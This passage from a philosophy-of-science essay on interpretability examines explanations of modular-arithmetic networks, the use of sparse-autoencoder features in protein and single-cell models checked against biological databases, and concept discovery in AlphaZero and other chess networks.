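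They didn't conclude that the coset account was false, because a poor choice in turning an informal explanation into a proof can ruin the guarantee even when the explanation is good. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and the results went in the same direction. A failed intervention can therefore refute an explanation, while a successful one gives it only modest support. A successful proof can confirm an explanation, while a failed one is only modest evidence against it.

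These proofs also bear on the indefeasibility thesis. Running the network on every pair is a long series of valid deductions from the weights, so Erasmus and colleagues would count it as explaining the outputs. It doesn't count as an explanation under Wu and colleagues' standard, because it compresses nothing. But their standard doesn't require a link to background knowledge. A symmetry that no mathematician had studied would shorten a proof as well as a familiar one, although researchers would have had more trouble finding it.

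### Approximate cosets

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) returned to addition and argued that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, which also uses something like cosets. They modelled it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose c is a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first fact limits c to the coset 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second limits it to the coset 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Only 10 is in both. Any pair of remainders fits exactly one number in this range, because 91 is 7 × 13 and these factors have no common divisor other than 1.

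The theorem can't split up a prime number such as 59. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to use cosets only when n had suitable factors. But even when it did, the networks often learned just one frequency that matched a factor, along with several that didn't. The researchers could see no real difference between the units with matching frequencies and the rest, so they loosened the definition of a coset.

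Consider a unit whose response to a follows a wave with a frequency of 11. If n is 66, the wave repeats exactly every six numbers, so the unit responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and 18, which belong to one coset. If n is 67, the wave is slightly out of step. Its height is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.96 at 18. These numbers are no longer equivalent, but the unit treats them almost alike. An approximate coset is a run of such numbers on either side of a central one, c:

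{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

When the frequency f and n have no common factor greater than 1, the step d is the number for which f × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Here n is 67 and d is 61, so adding d mod 67 is the same as subtracting 6.

In the proposed algorithm, each frequency picks out an approximate coset with the right answer at its centre. A wrong answer may be close to the centre for one frequency, but it is unlikely to be close for all of them, so the right answer wins when the network adds up the scores. McCracken and colleagues estimated how many frequencies this takes:

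m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Here m is the number of frequencies, drawn at random, and ρ is the desired probability of success. Success means that the right answer, which scores m, beats every other answer by more than δ × m. For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 4.65, so five frequencies suffice. The right answer then scores 5, and there is at least a 90% chance that all the others score less than 4.5. If n is a hundred times larger, nine frequencies are enough. The derivation uses approximations and assumes that all frequencies are equally strong, and McCracken and colleagues describe it as a heuristic.

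Their experiments covered transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. For the simpler networks, n ranged from 3 to 4,999, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, as it did for clocks and pizzas. They also replaced the units' inputs with pure waves, or sums of waves, and accuracy stayed at 100% under a wide range of training conditions. In the deeper layers of transformers, this worked only if they included waves in a + b as well as separate waves in a and b. When they rescaled units from Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks to the same frequency, the units looked alike.

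Some of their results count against the matrix account even for addition. When they trained networks on small batches of examples, about 5% of the weights that encode the numbers were below −1 or above 1. Every entry in a rotation matrix is between −1 and 1, so these weights can't simply be a table of rotations.

McCracken and colleagues prove that units in the first layer respond only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge in an appendix that any wave would satisfy this theorem. Their definition even allows an approximate coset to include every number. The theorem therefore adds nothing to the claim that the units follow waves, and the argument pattern is only as stringent as that claim. The number of frequencies tests the theory better, because it could have turned out differently. So does a result for n = 66, where exact cosets exist and networks of every type tended to learn frequencies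 that produce them.

### Whether the shared account explains more

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search method that two programmers implement in different ways. Knowing the method explains why both programs find the same item, but not why one needs more memory. Similarly, the shared account of addition explains why clocks and pizzas both use only a few frequencies, which neither formula explains by itself. It doesn't explain why a pizza network reduced to one circle fails on nearly opposite numbers, because it leaves out the step that distinguishes a pizza from a clock.

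In Friedman's example, the kinetic theory entails the gas laws, within limits, so physicists who adopt it lose nothing. The shared account doesn't entail the pizza formula, so anyone who wants to predict the pizza algorithm's errors has to add the formula back. By Kitcher's standard, the account gains by using one pattern for many networks, but it reaches weaker conclusions about each one.

It also doesn't explain why networks with a single layer of hidden units and no trainable encoding of the numbers learn all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies, while networks with an extra layer or a trainable encoding learn only a few. McCracken and colleagues discovered how to cause this change but don't know why it happens.

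*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that units of nearly the same form are enough. If n is an odd prime and the waves have random starting points, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the network gets wider, for any nonzero frequencies. A very wide network can therefore answer correctly without the extra frequencies, though they increase the correct answer's lead over the others. The proof doesn't show that training will produce such units. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them, or something close, in a very different network, which adds numbers shown as images and produces an image of the answer. That network also combines waves using trigonometric identities.

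Multiplication is a clearer case of outside knowledge adding to an explanation. Researchers who analysed networks that had learned to calculate (a × b) mod p, for a prime p, found a dense mixture of all frequencies and suspected a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the mess to the researchers' analysis, which had sorted the numbers in the order that suits addition. Number theorists have long known a better order for multiplication, which lists the numbers as successive powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except 0. To multiply 2 by 6, one can write them as 3² and 3³, add the exponents and look up 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

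When the researchers put the numbers in this order, only a few frequencies remained, and they could see that the network was adding exponents on circles. The weights had not changed, but a fact from number theory let the researchers recognize what had looked like a separate, barely intelligible algorithm as another use of the clock. Unlike merging clocks and pizzas, this step lost no detail about the network.

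### Whether a mechanist needs it

Some philosophers would say that describing the circuit is enough to explain the model. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should explain AI systems as biologists explain organisms, by finding the parts that matter and showing how they work together. Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in an image network. It has about 50,000 weights in five layers, and it builds lines from simple patterns and curves from lines. When a researcher set the weights by hand from this description, the resulting circuit responded very much like the original.

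Kästner and Crook don't discuss modular addition, but their view suggests that explaining a network's answers doesn't require an account that also covers other networks. Someone who has found a pizza network's circles, its midpoints and the step that identifies the slice can explain any of its answers, whether or not another network uses a clock. This seems right for a question about one network's output. The explanation also meets the background-knowledge condition without a shared account, because it already relies on trigonometry.

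But the reply assumes that researchers know the circuit. In the card experiments, two teams thought they did, and each had left something out. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how ReLU could multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues' description allowed many choices of weights, including some that would not have worked. The gaps became clear when Wu and colleagues tried to combine the two accounts and prove something from the result. Kästner and Crook themselves require researchers to rule out rival explanations, so a mechanist has good reason to look for a shared account even if the finished explanation does not need one.

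Mechanists also have a practical reason to rely on similarities between networks. One objection to their work is that nobody could study large models as fast as companies build them. Kästner and Crook reply that findings about one language model may well transfer to others. The clock and pizza networks show that findings may transfer only in part. Someone who had studied only the clock network would correctly expect circles and a handful of frequencies in the pizza network, but would also expect multiplication, which it doesn't use, and would not expect its trouble with opposite numbers.

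### Explaining how the networks learn

All of these accounts describe trained networks, and researchers could agree on what a network has learned without agreeing on how training produced it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that two families of circuits matter in modular addition, one that memorises and one that uses trigonometry. This proposal and Nanda and colleagues' three phases of training could together become a general argument pattern for how such networks learn.

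An explanation of training would first have to hold up when the data or their order change, a test that Stein and Raidl proposed. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to sort images of shapes, and its accuracy on new images depended on how long it had trained on regular shapes, such as squares and circles, before training on more varied ones.

The studies of arithmetic come close to such a test but do not run it. Chughtai and colleagues' main network learned to distinguish odd from even reorderings after about 250 passes through the data, and learned its other set of matrices after about 50,000, but the order in which networks learned such sets varied between runs. When McCracken and colleagues changed the batch size, the weights changed but the core structure did not differ significantly. Neither result shows whether the three phases would still occur if, for example, a network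 saw all the sums of small numbers first. If they did, researchers could explain grokking in the same way whatever the order of the examples, but if each order required its own explanation, Stein and Raidl's worry would be justified even for networks that all end up using waves to add.

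## Protein and cell models matched to biological databases

A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does in a cell. Biologists have large databases in which curators record laboratory findings about individual proteins, but they have no theory of proteins as complete as the mathematics of modular addition. Researchers who look inside a network trained on proteins compare what they find with the records in these databases.

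A protein language model treats a protein as a sentence and its amino acids as words. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) describes how engineers trained ESM-2, a widely used model, by hiding about 15% of the amino acids in each chain and having the network predict them from the rest. The training included no information about what any protein does, but evolution leaves patterns that help with the predictions. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so each helps predict the other. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, cite evidence that these networks mainly store such patterns and don't learn the physics of proteins.

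### Splitting a network's activity into features

The smallest version of ESM-2 has six layers, and each layer represents every amino acid in a chain by 320 numbers, one per unit. Many units respond to several unrelated things, like the image unit for cat heads, car bodies and bees. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these combinations. The ones that Simon and Zou trained work as follows:

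1. The encoder turns the 320 numbers, x, into 10,240 feature values, f₁, f₂ and so on. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero:

   f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

2. The decoder rebuilds x. Each feature has a fixed list of 320 numbers, d, which the decoder multiplies by the feature's value before adding everything up:

   x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

3. Training adjusts both parts to make the loss small:

   loss = mean squared difference between x and x̂ + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

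The first term of the loss pushes the autoencoder towards an accurate copy, and the second pushes it towards a copy made from few active features. Suppose a layer had only two units, with values (3, 4), and the autoencoder had three features with the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild (3, 4) exactly by setting the first feature to 3 and the second to 4, which makes the second term 7λ. Setting only the third feature to 5 gives the same copy with a second term of 5λ, so training pushes the autoencoder towards that solution. Other researchers use a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest feature values and so can be trained without the second term.

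Nothing in the loss refers to biology, so researchers have to determine afterwards whether a feature means anything to a biologist.

### Scoring a feature against Swiss-Prot

Swiss-Prot is the part of the UniProt protein database that curators have reviewed. Simon and Zou took 50,000 of its proteins and 433 of the concepts that curators use to label stretches of a chain, such as "zinc finger" or "signal peptide". They scored every feature against every concept:

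1. They rescaled the feature so that its highest value was 1, and counted it as on wherever it exceeded a threshold. They tried five thresholds and kept the best.
2. Precision is the share of the amino acids with the feature on that carry the label.
3. Recall is the share of labelled regions in which the feature comes on at least once.
4. The score is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A feature matched a concept if F1 was above 0.5 on one half of the proteins and again on the other half.

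Recall can be much higher when it is counted by region instead of by single amino acid. One feature activates at two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, an enzyme region hundreds of amino acids long, and nowhere else in the test set, so its precision is 1. Its recall and F1 are both 1 when recall is counted by region. If recall were counted by amino acid, it would be 0.011, for an F1 of about 0.02.

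The passing score is fairly low. A feature with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.7 scores 0.51 and passes, even though most of the places where it activates don't carry the label. Three features in one group all matched "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a barrel-shaped part of proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria. One scored 0.998. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 because they also responded to many other barrels, so "beta barrel" would have been a more accurate label for them.

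Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, and the matches covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of ESM-2's own units per layer matched, covering 15 concepts. Some of this increase comes from having 32 times as many features as units. But when Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated the whole procedure, no feature matched any Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. The matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, not only on the number of features. *RumiFold* (2026), which trained autoencoders on a language model that folds proteins, used an untrained autoencoder as its control. Its labelling rule labelled 13.7% of the features of one trained autoencoder and 1.1% of those of the untrained one.

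Background knowledge also influenced which features were available to label. For each layer, Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders with different settings and kept the one whose best features agreed most closely with Swiss-Prot. Testing on separate proteins guards against chance matches, but this choice still favours autoencoders whose features resemble known biology. Even so, less than a fifth of the features across layers can be labelled with Swiss-Prot concepts.

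### Using features to fill gaps in a database

When a feature activates where Swiss-Prot has no label, either the feature or the database may be wrong. One feature responds to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the remaining protein in another database, InterPro. They found a similar gap for peptidase S1, a region of certain protein-cutting enzymes. A third feature suggested where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but they could not confirm this in any database and say it needs further work.

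An open review on PREreview questioned whether the network was needed to find the missing Nudix label. Biologists routinely use a program called BLAST to find a protein's relatives by comparing sequences, then copy the relatives' labels. If BLAST would also have found the Nudix label, the feature was right but contributed nothing new.

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, went further by matching features to more than 20 sources of labels and checking whether the stretches of protein that activate a feature have similar three-dimensional shapes. Their program identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by shape. It also found 615 features, out of 10,240, that picked out consistent shapes in unlabelled proteins known only from DNA collected in the environment. A shared shape is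 better evidence than a second list of labels because people can check it even when no database has a label for the protein.

A label that fits a feature well in one dataset can fail in another. Evo 2, a network trained on DNA, has a feature that its developers associated with prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* tested the feature on other genomes and found that it activated cleanly at the prophages in some, but was noisy or activated elsewhere in others.

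### A match, a use and a cause

For the Nudix feature, a researcher might want to make any of these claims:

- **Match:** the feature comes on where curators have marked a Nudix box.
- **Use:** ESM-2 relies on the feature when it predicts hidden amino acids.
- **Cause:** the amino acid it marks helps the enzyme do its work.

F1 scores are evidence that something in a model matches a biological database, not that the model uses it to make predictions. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, also warns that although attention in protein models often links amino acids that are close together in the folded chain, this doesn't prove that the models rely on structure for their predictions.

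To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the output. Simon and Zou tested features in ESM-2 that respond to glycine in repeating patterns, as in collagen, where this amino acid appears at every third position. They gave the model a short chain with a glycine in second place and a blank in fifth, then raised three of these features at the glycine only. The predicted probability of glycine in the blank rose. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers raised them. ESM-2 therefore uses the three features to continue a repeating pattern, at least in the few chains they tested.

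*RumiFold* tested a whole dictionary of features by replacing the network's internal numbers with the autoencoder's copy of them. The network's score for answers about protein function fell only from 0.781 to 0.774. Together, the features must contain nearly everything the network needs for this task, although any single feature might be irrelevant.

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict proteins' properties from features of the protein model ESM-2, then looked up the features with the most weight. The probe for which proteins end up in the cell's nucleus relied on features for nuclear localisation signals, short patterns that let a protein enter. Biologists already knew that these signals direct proteins to the nucleus, so the causal explanation came from their knowledge. The probe for heat tolerance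 relied mostly on how common certain amino acids were. An early-layer probe for where a chain coils into a helix relied on a feature for proline, which often sits at the ends of helices. These results show which features the probes use, which is easy to mistake for evidence of what ESM-2 itself uses. ESM-2 was trained to fill in blanks in protein sequences, and it may use the same features differently or not at all.

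Evidence about causes has to come from outside the network. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. In a deep mutational scan, a laboratory makes many versions of a protein, each with an altered amino acid, and measures how well they work. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared such scans with features matched to known functional regions. Proteins had lost more function in the laboratory when the alteration pushed one of these features below its normal level at more positions. In five tests of kinases, a family of enzymes, the drops were concentrated in a region where damage severely impairs the enzyme. The features were found without using any scan results. The comparison is good evidence that labelled features mark places that matter to a working protein, though it doesn't show how those places contribute.

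### An atlas of two cell models

Every cell in a body has nearly the same genes, but each gene is more active in some cells than in others. Geneformer and scGPT are networks trained on measurements of gene activity in about 30 million and 33 million single cells, respectively. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of both networks, with 32 features active at a time, and produced an atlas of 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

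To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether unusually many of them belonged to a group listed in one of five databases. If 100 of 10,000 genes belong to a pathway, 20 genes picked at random would include an average of 0.2 pathway genes, so five would be far more than expected. By this test, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's received at least one label. One significant overlap is a much weaker requirement than the F1 score used for proteins, so the higher percentages don't mean that the cell models are easier to interpret.

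Depending on the layer, 41% to 55% of Geneformer's features had no label. For scGPT the figure was about 66% to 71%. Kendiukhov asked whether Geneformer's unlabelled features were noise, and looked at which features tended to be active together, using this measure for features i and j:

log₂ [P(i and j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

This is the ratio that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use for co-explanation, applied to two features. A clustering program then sorted the features into modules. In the four layers that Kendiukhov examined, most unlabelled features shared a module with labelled ones:

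| Layer | Unlabelled features | In a module with labelled features | All features in any module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,906 | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 2,193 | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| 11 | 2,015 | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| 17 | 2,426 | 96.2% | 97.7% |

The percentages in the third column are less impressive when compared with the last column. There were only 6 to 12 modules per layer, and they covered almost everything, so Kendiukhov concedes that membership may have been "nearly unavoidable". Features may also be active together because of shared statistical properties rather than shared biology, and no experiment disturbed the cells to check. Kendiukhov concludes only that most unlabelled features are not random noise.

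Even that conclusion is a little generous. Only 274 features across these four layers belonged to no module, and 236 of them (86%) were unlabelled, meaning they could not be identified from any database, compared with 47% of all features. A second test grouped unlabelled features by the genes they shared, but placed only 2% to 3% of them in clusters. Some clusters were recognisable, such as one for the proteins that make up ribosomes, where cells make protein.

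To test whether Geneformer uses its features as their labels suggest, Kendiukhov deleted 50 well-labelled features from layer 11, one at a time. The typical deletion disturbed the output for genes in the feature's labelled group 2.36 times as much as for other genes. The most specific feature had a ratio of 114.5, mainly because its effect on other genes was close to zero. The same experiment on scGPT found no such difference (the median ratio was 0.98), perhaps because Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same activity value. The labels on Geneformer's features therefore provide some information about how the network uses them. Kendiukhov did not test the unlabelled features.

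### Disturbing the cells

Two genes, A and B, may be active in the same cells because A switches on B, because B switches on A, or because a third gene switches on both. Measurements of undisturbed cells fit all three accounts, just as the pneumonia records fitted both accounts of asthma. If B becomes less active when biologists suppress A, the first account is the best supported.

Kendiukhov used data from an experiment in which biologists had suppressed genes one at a time, and tested 100 of those genes. They included 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that turn other genes up or down. For 92 of the 100 genes, at least one Geneformer feature changed significantly, so the network's activity reflected the disturbance. But the features that changed matched the genes a transcription factor controls in only 3 of the 48 cases, or 6%, below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the threshold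 for success.

The first autoencoder was trained on a single cell type, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of tissues. The second succeeded for 5 of the 48, none of them among the original 3. If each test had a 5% chance of a false success, chance alone would produce two or three on average. Because the two sets of successes don't overlap, most of them could plausibly be due to chance.

Kendiukhov blames Geneformer, not the autoencoder. That is probably right, but the mixed tissues rule out only one fault in the method. Both autoencoders had the same design, the test used just 20 cells per suppressed gene, and the list of known targets contains only a fraction of the real ones. A network could also encode regulation in combinations of features that this test would miss.

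In a follow-up, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov deleted features in early layers and recorded which later ones changed. In one chain, a feature for DNA damage affected one in a middle layer, which in turn affected a late feature for the point when a cell prepares to divide. This resembles a known sequence in real cells, where DNA damage triggers checks that stop division. In Geneformer, 52.9% of the connections between two labelled features joined features that shared a label. Some pairs shared more than a hundred labels, and features with that many will often share one by chance, so randomly paired features would be a useful comparison.

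These deletions show that one part of the network depends on another, but not that the layers follow the order of events in a cell, because a network that had learned only which genes are active together could contain the same chain. When Kendiukhov compared the results with gene suppression experiments, the direction of the effect was right 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Kendiukhov again concluded that the model encodes which genes are active together, not which genes control others.

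### What an unmatched feature could be

Most simply, a feature may lack a match because the database doesn't list a pattern that biologists already know. Simon and Zou found a group of features with no Swiss-Prot match that responded to specific sites in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars. They identified the pattern by looking at the proteins that activated the features. Language models can now describe features in bulk, and *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 described all 16,384 features of one autoencoder. When every feature has a description, readers can no longer treat a missing label as a warning, and the accuracy of each description matters more.

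The method can also create features. Adams and colleagues found more features specific to one protein family when they allowed fewer features to be active at once or enlarged the dictionary. ESM-2 had not changed, so the autoencoder's settings partly determine which features there are to explain. Some features may reflect only the composition of the data, like those for single amino acids that remained after Simon and Zou shuffled the weights.

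Several tests could separate these possibilities:

1. Train the autoencoder again from a different random start. A feature that doesn't return is probably an accident of fitting.
2. Repeat this on a network with shuffled weights. A feature that also appears there doesn't depend on what the network learned.
3. Delete the feature from the original network. If no prediction changes on a wide range of inputs, the network has little use for it.
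4. Compare the shapes of the protein regions that activate it, as Silberg and colleagues did, and look for relatives with known functions.
5. Alter those regions in a laboratory, along with similar regions that don't activate the feature, and measure what the protein can still do.

Only the last could confirm an unknown biological cause. The mutational scans came close to such an experiment, but they tested features that already had labels. Adams and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind on unexplained features as a next step, and Kendiukhov's atlas includes none.

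Requiring a database match would be a poor way to apply the background-knowledge condition. It would reject features that curators haven't recorded yet, including those most likely to teach biologists something. But an unmatched feature doesn't explain anything about proteins until someone connects it to a structure, a function or an experimental result. Before then, it is at most a hypothesis, as Deep Patient's patterns were.

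Adams and colleagues describe a feature that is a good candidate for testing. It helps their probe predict which proteins end up in a membrane, and it responds mostly to long runs of the amino acid alanine. A run of alanines is easy to understand, but people don't know why it should go with membranes. Adams and colleagues suggest several possible explanations: biased training data, a limitation of the autoencoder or of ESM-2, or an undiscovered mechanism. A laboratory could break up the run in a membrane protein and see whether the protein still reaches the membrane, then make equally large changes elsewhere in the chain for comparison. If only breaking the run keeps the protein from reaching the membrane, the feature marks part of a cause. If the protein still gets there, the alanines probably just tend to occur in proteins that reach the membrane by other means.

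## Chess programs and concepts people lacked

Knowledge that people lack is easier to look for in chess than in protein biology. When a protein feature matches no database entry, biologists need laboratory experiments to find out whether it is a discovery or an accident of fitting the model. In chess, the best programs beat every human player, centuries of recorded games show roughly what people know, and anyone can check a surprising move by playing on from it.

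### Human concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A search program uses the network to explore lines of play before choosing a move.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) investigated which human concepts they could read from AlphaZero's network. They treated a concept as a rule that gives each position a number, such as 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 of these rules and took others from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers had turned ideas like king safety into formulas. For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe at every layer and stage of training,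 using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network. Their scores rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the trained network, the scores rose through roughly the first ten of 20 layers and then levelled off. The network was therefore computing information about these concepts that a linear probe could not get from the input.

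McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate of the result from human concepts alone:

estimate ≈ tanh(w₁ × material + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × king safety + … + b)

Material is the total value of a player's pieces, and tanh keeps the estimate between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). The weights for material and space were clearly different from zero after 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility were clearly different from zero only after 8,000 steps, and grew substantially from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He thought the first big improvement was in judging material and the next was mainly in king safety, which matches the order in which the weights changed.

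AlphaZero's concepts developed similarly across training runs, but its choice of moves differed. In one position from a well-known opening, two runs gave about 90% probability to one reply, and two others gave nearly as much to a different reply. Human experts consider the two replies equally good.

The probes show only correlation, and they fit the later layers less well. As AlphaZero got stronger, its activity first came to match Stockfish's formula for threats more closely, then less closely. When the researchers broke down the later layers' activity without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the resulting factors. In a 2021 preprint of the study, McGrath and colleagues had warned that if strong networks shared no concepts with people, even faithful explanations would be hard to understand. Their results ruled out that worst case but did not show what the later layers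 were doing.

### Searching for ideas outside human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched two of those later layers for concepts that nobody had specified in advance. They represented a concept by a vector v, a list of numbers with one entry for each unit in a layer. They found candidates as follows:

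1. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. Positions like these probably involve something the program learned late.
2. For each position, they recorded the line of play that the search chose and some lines that it rejected.
3. They looked for the v with the smallest entries that ranked the chosen line above the rejected ones at every move.

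For one rejected line, step 3 is this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the layer's internal numbers after t moves of the chosen line and the rejected line, respectively, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. In practice the two sides have to differ by some margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition.

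Suppose a layer has two units, and subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives (2, 0) after one move and (2, −2) after two. With a margin of 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0), which uses only the first unit. If a plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many vectors found this way fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the concept's vector ranked the chosen line above a rejected one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move less than 20% of the time, trained it on some of the concept's prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate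 concepts.

A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each v from a limited number of basic patterns of activity, taken either from grandmasters' games or from AlphaZero's:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

The researchers kept a concept only if its score stayed positive for every number of patterns they allowed. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both tests.

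The novelty score measures what people have played, which may differ from what they know. A grandmaster might understand a plan but avoid it because one slip would lose the game. The score is also calculated from AlphaZero's representation of the human games. Passing the filter is good evidence that an idea is rare in human play, but weaker evidence that no human knew it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

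Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the players looked for the best move. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

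| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for that mix of results, so the evidence is weaker than the reported error implies.

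The study also describes no control group of players who solved the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions to the first, or after studying random AlphaZero positions. The researchers had made the comparison with random positions for the student network. The players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players of this strength already look for unusual ideas. They call the study a proof of concept. They also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the scores measure agreement with the program.

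Better evidence that people can learn from such programs comes from the board game Go. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarises earlier findings that Go professionals' moves improved after a free AlphaZero-style program appeared in 2017. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to it, did not improve significantly. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites a finding that human openings also became more inventive. The Go findings include a comparison group, which the grandmaster study lacks, but they can't show whether players acquired new concepts or only memorised good moves.

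One of the chess puzzles shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The player moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter of Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which normally loses. White stood better after this sacrifice, but would have been lost if Black's pawn had still been on its old square.

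Every idea in that explanation is old. People lacked whatever connects this puzzle with others for the same concept, such as one in which White prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles have in common. In Kitcher's terms, their description is not very stringent, because many ordinary chess plans would fit it. Even so, the player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

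### Concepts that fade in later layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another strong chess network, a transformer with 270 million weights and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without any search. They reported that human concepts become harder to find deeper in the network, and concluded that its later layers "think like aliens". They tested six concepts, including the knight outpost, an advanced square where a knight is hard to drive away. Probes recognised the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% by layer 15, where guessing would score about 50%.

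They also used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions:

| Concept (sparse vector probe) | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
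| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10% to 20% and attribute it to memorised patterns. But across all six concepts and three kinds of probe, the drops range from about 1 to 12 percentage points and average 7.6. Some drop is unsurprising, since the network plays Chess960 at close to amateur level. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, but they had fewer than 200 positions to learn from, so their results don't show that the network's representations of Chess960 are unstable.

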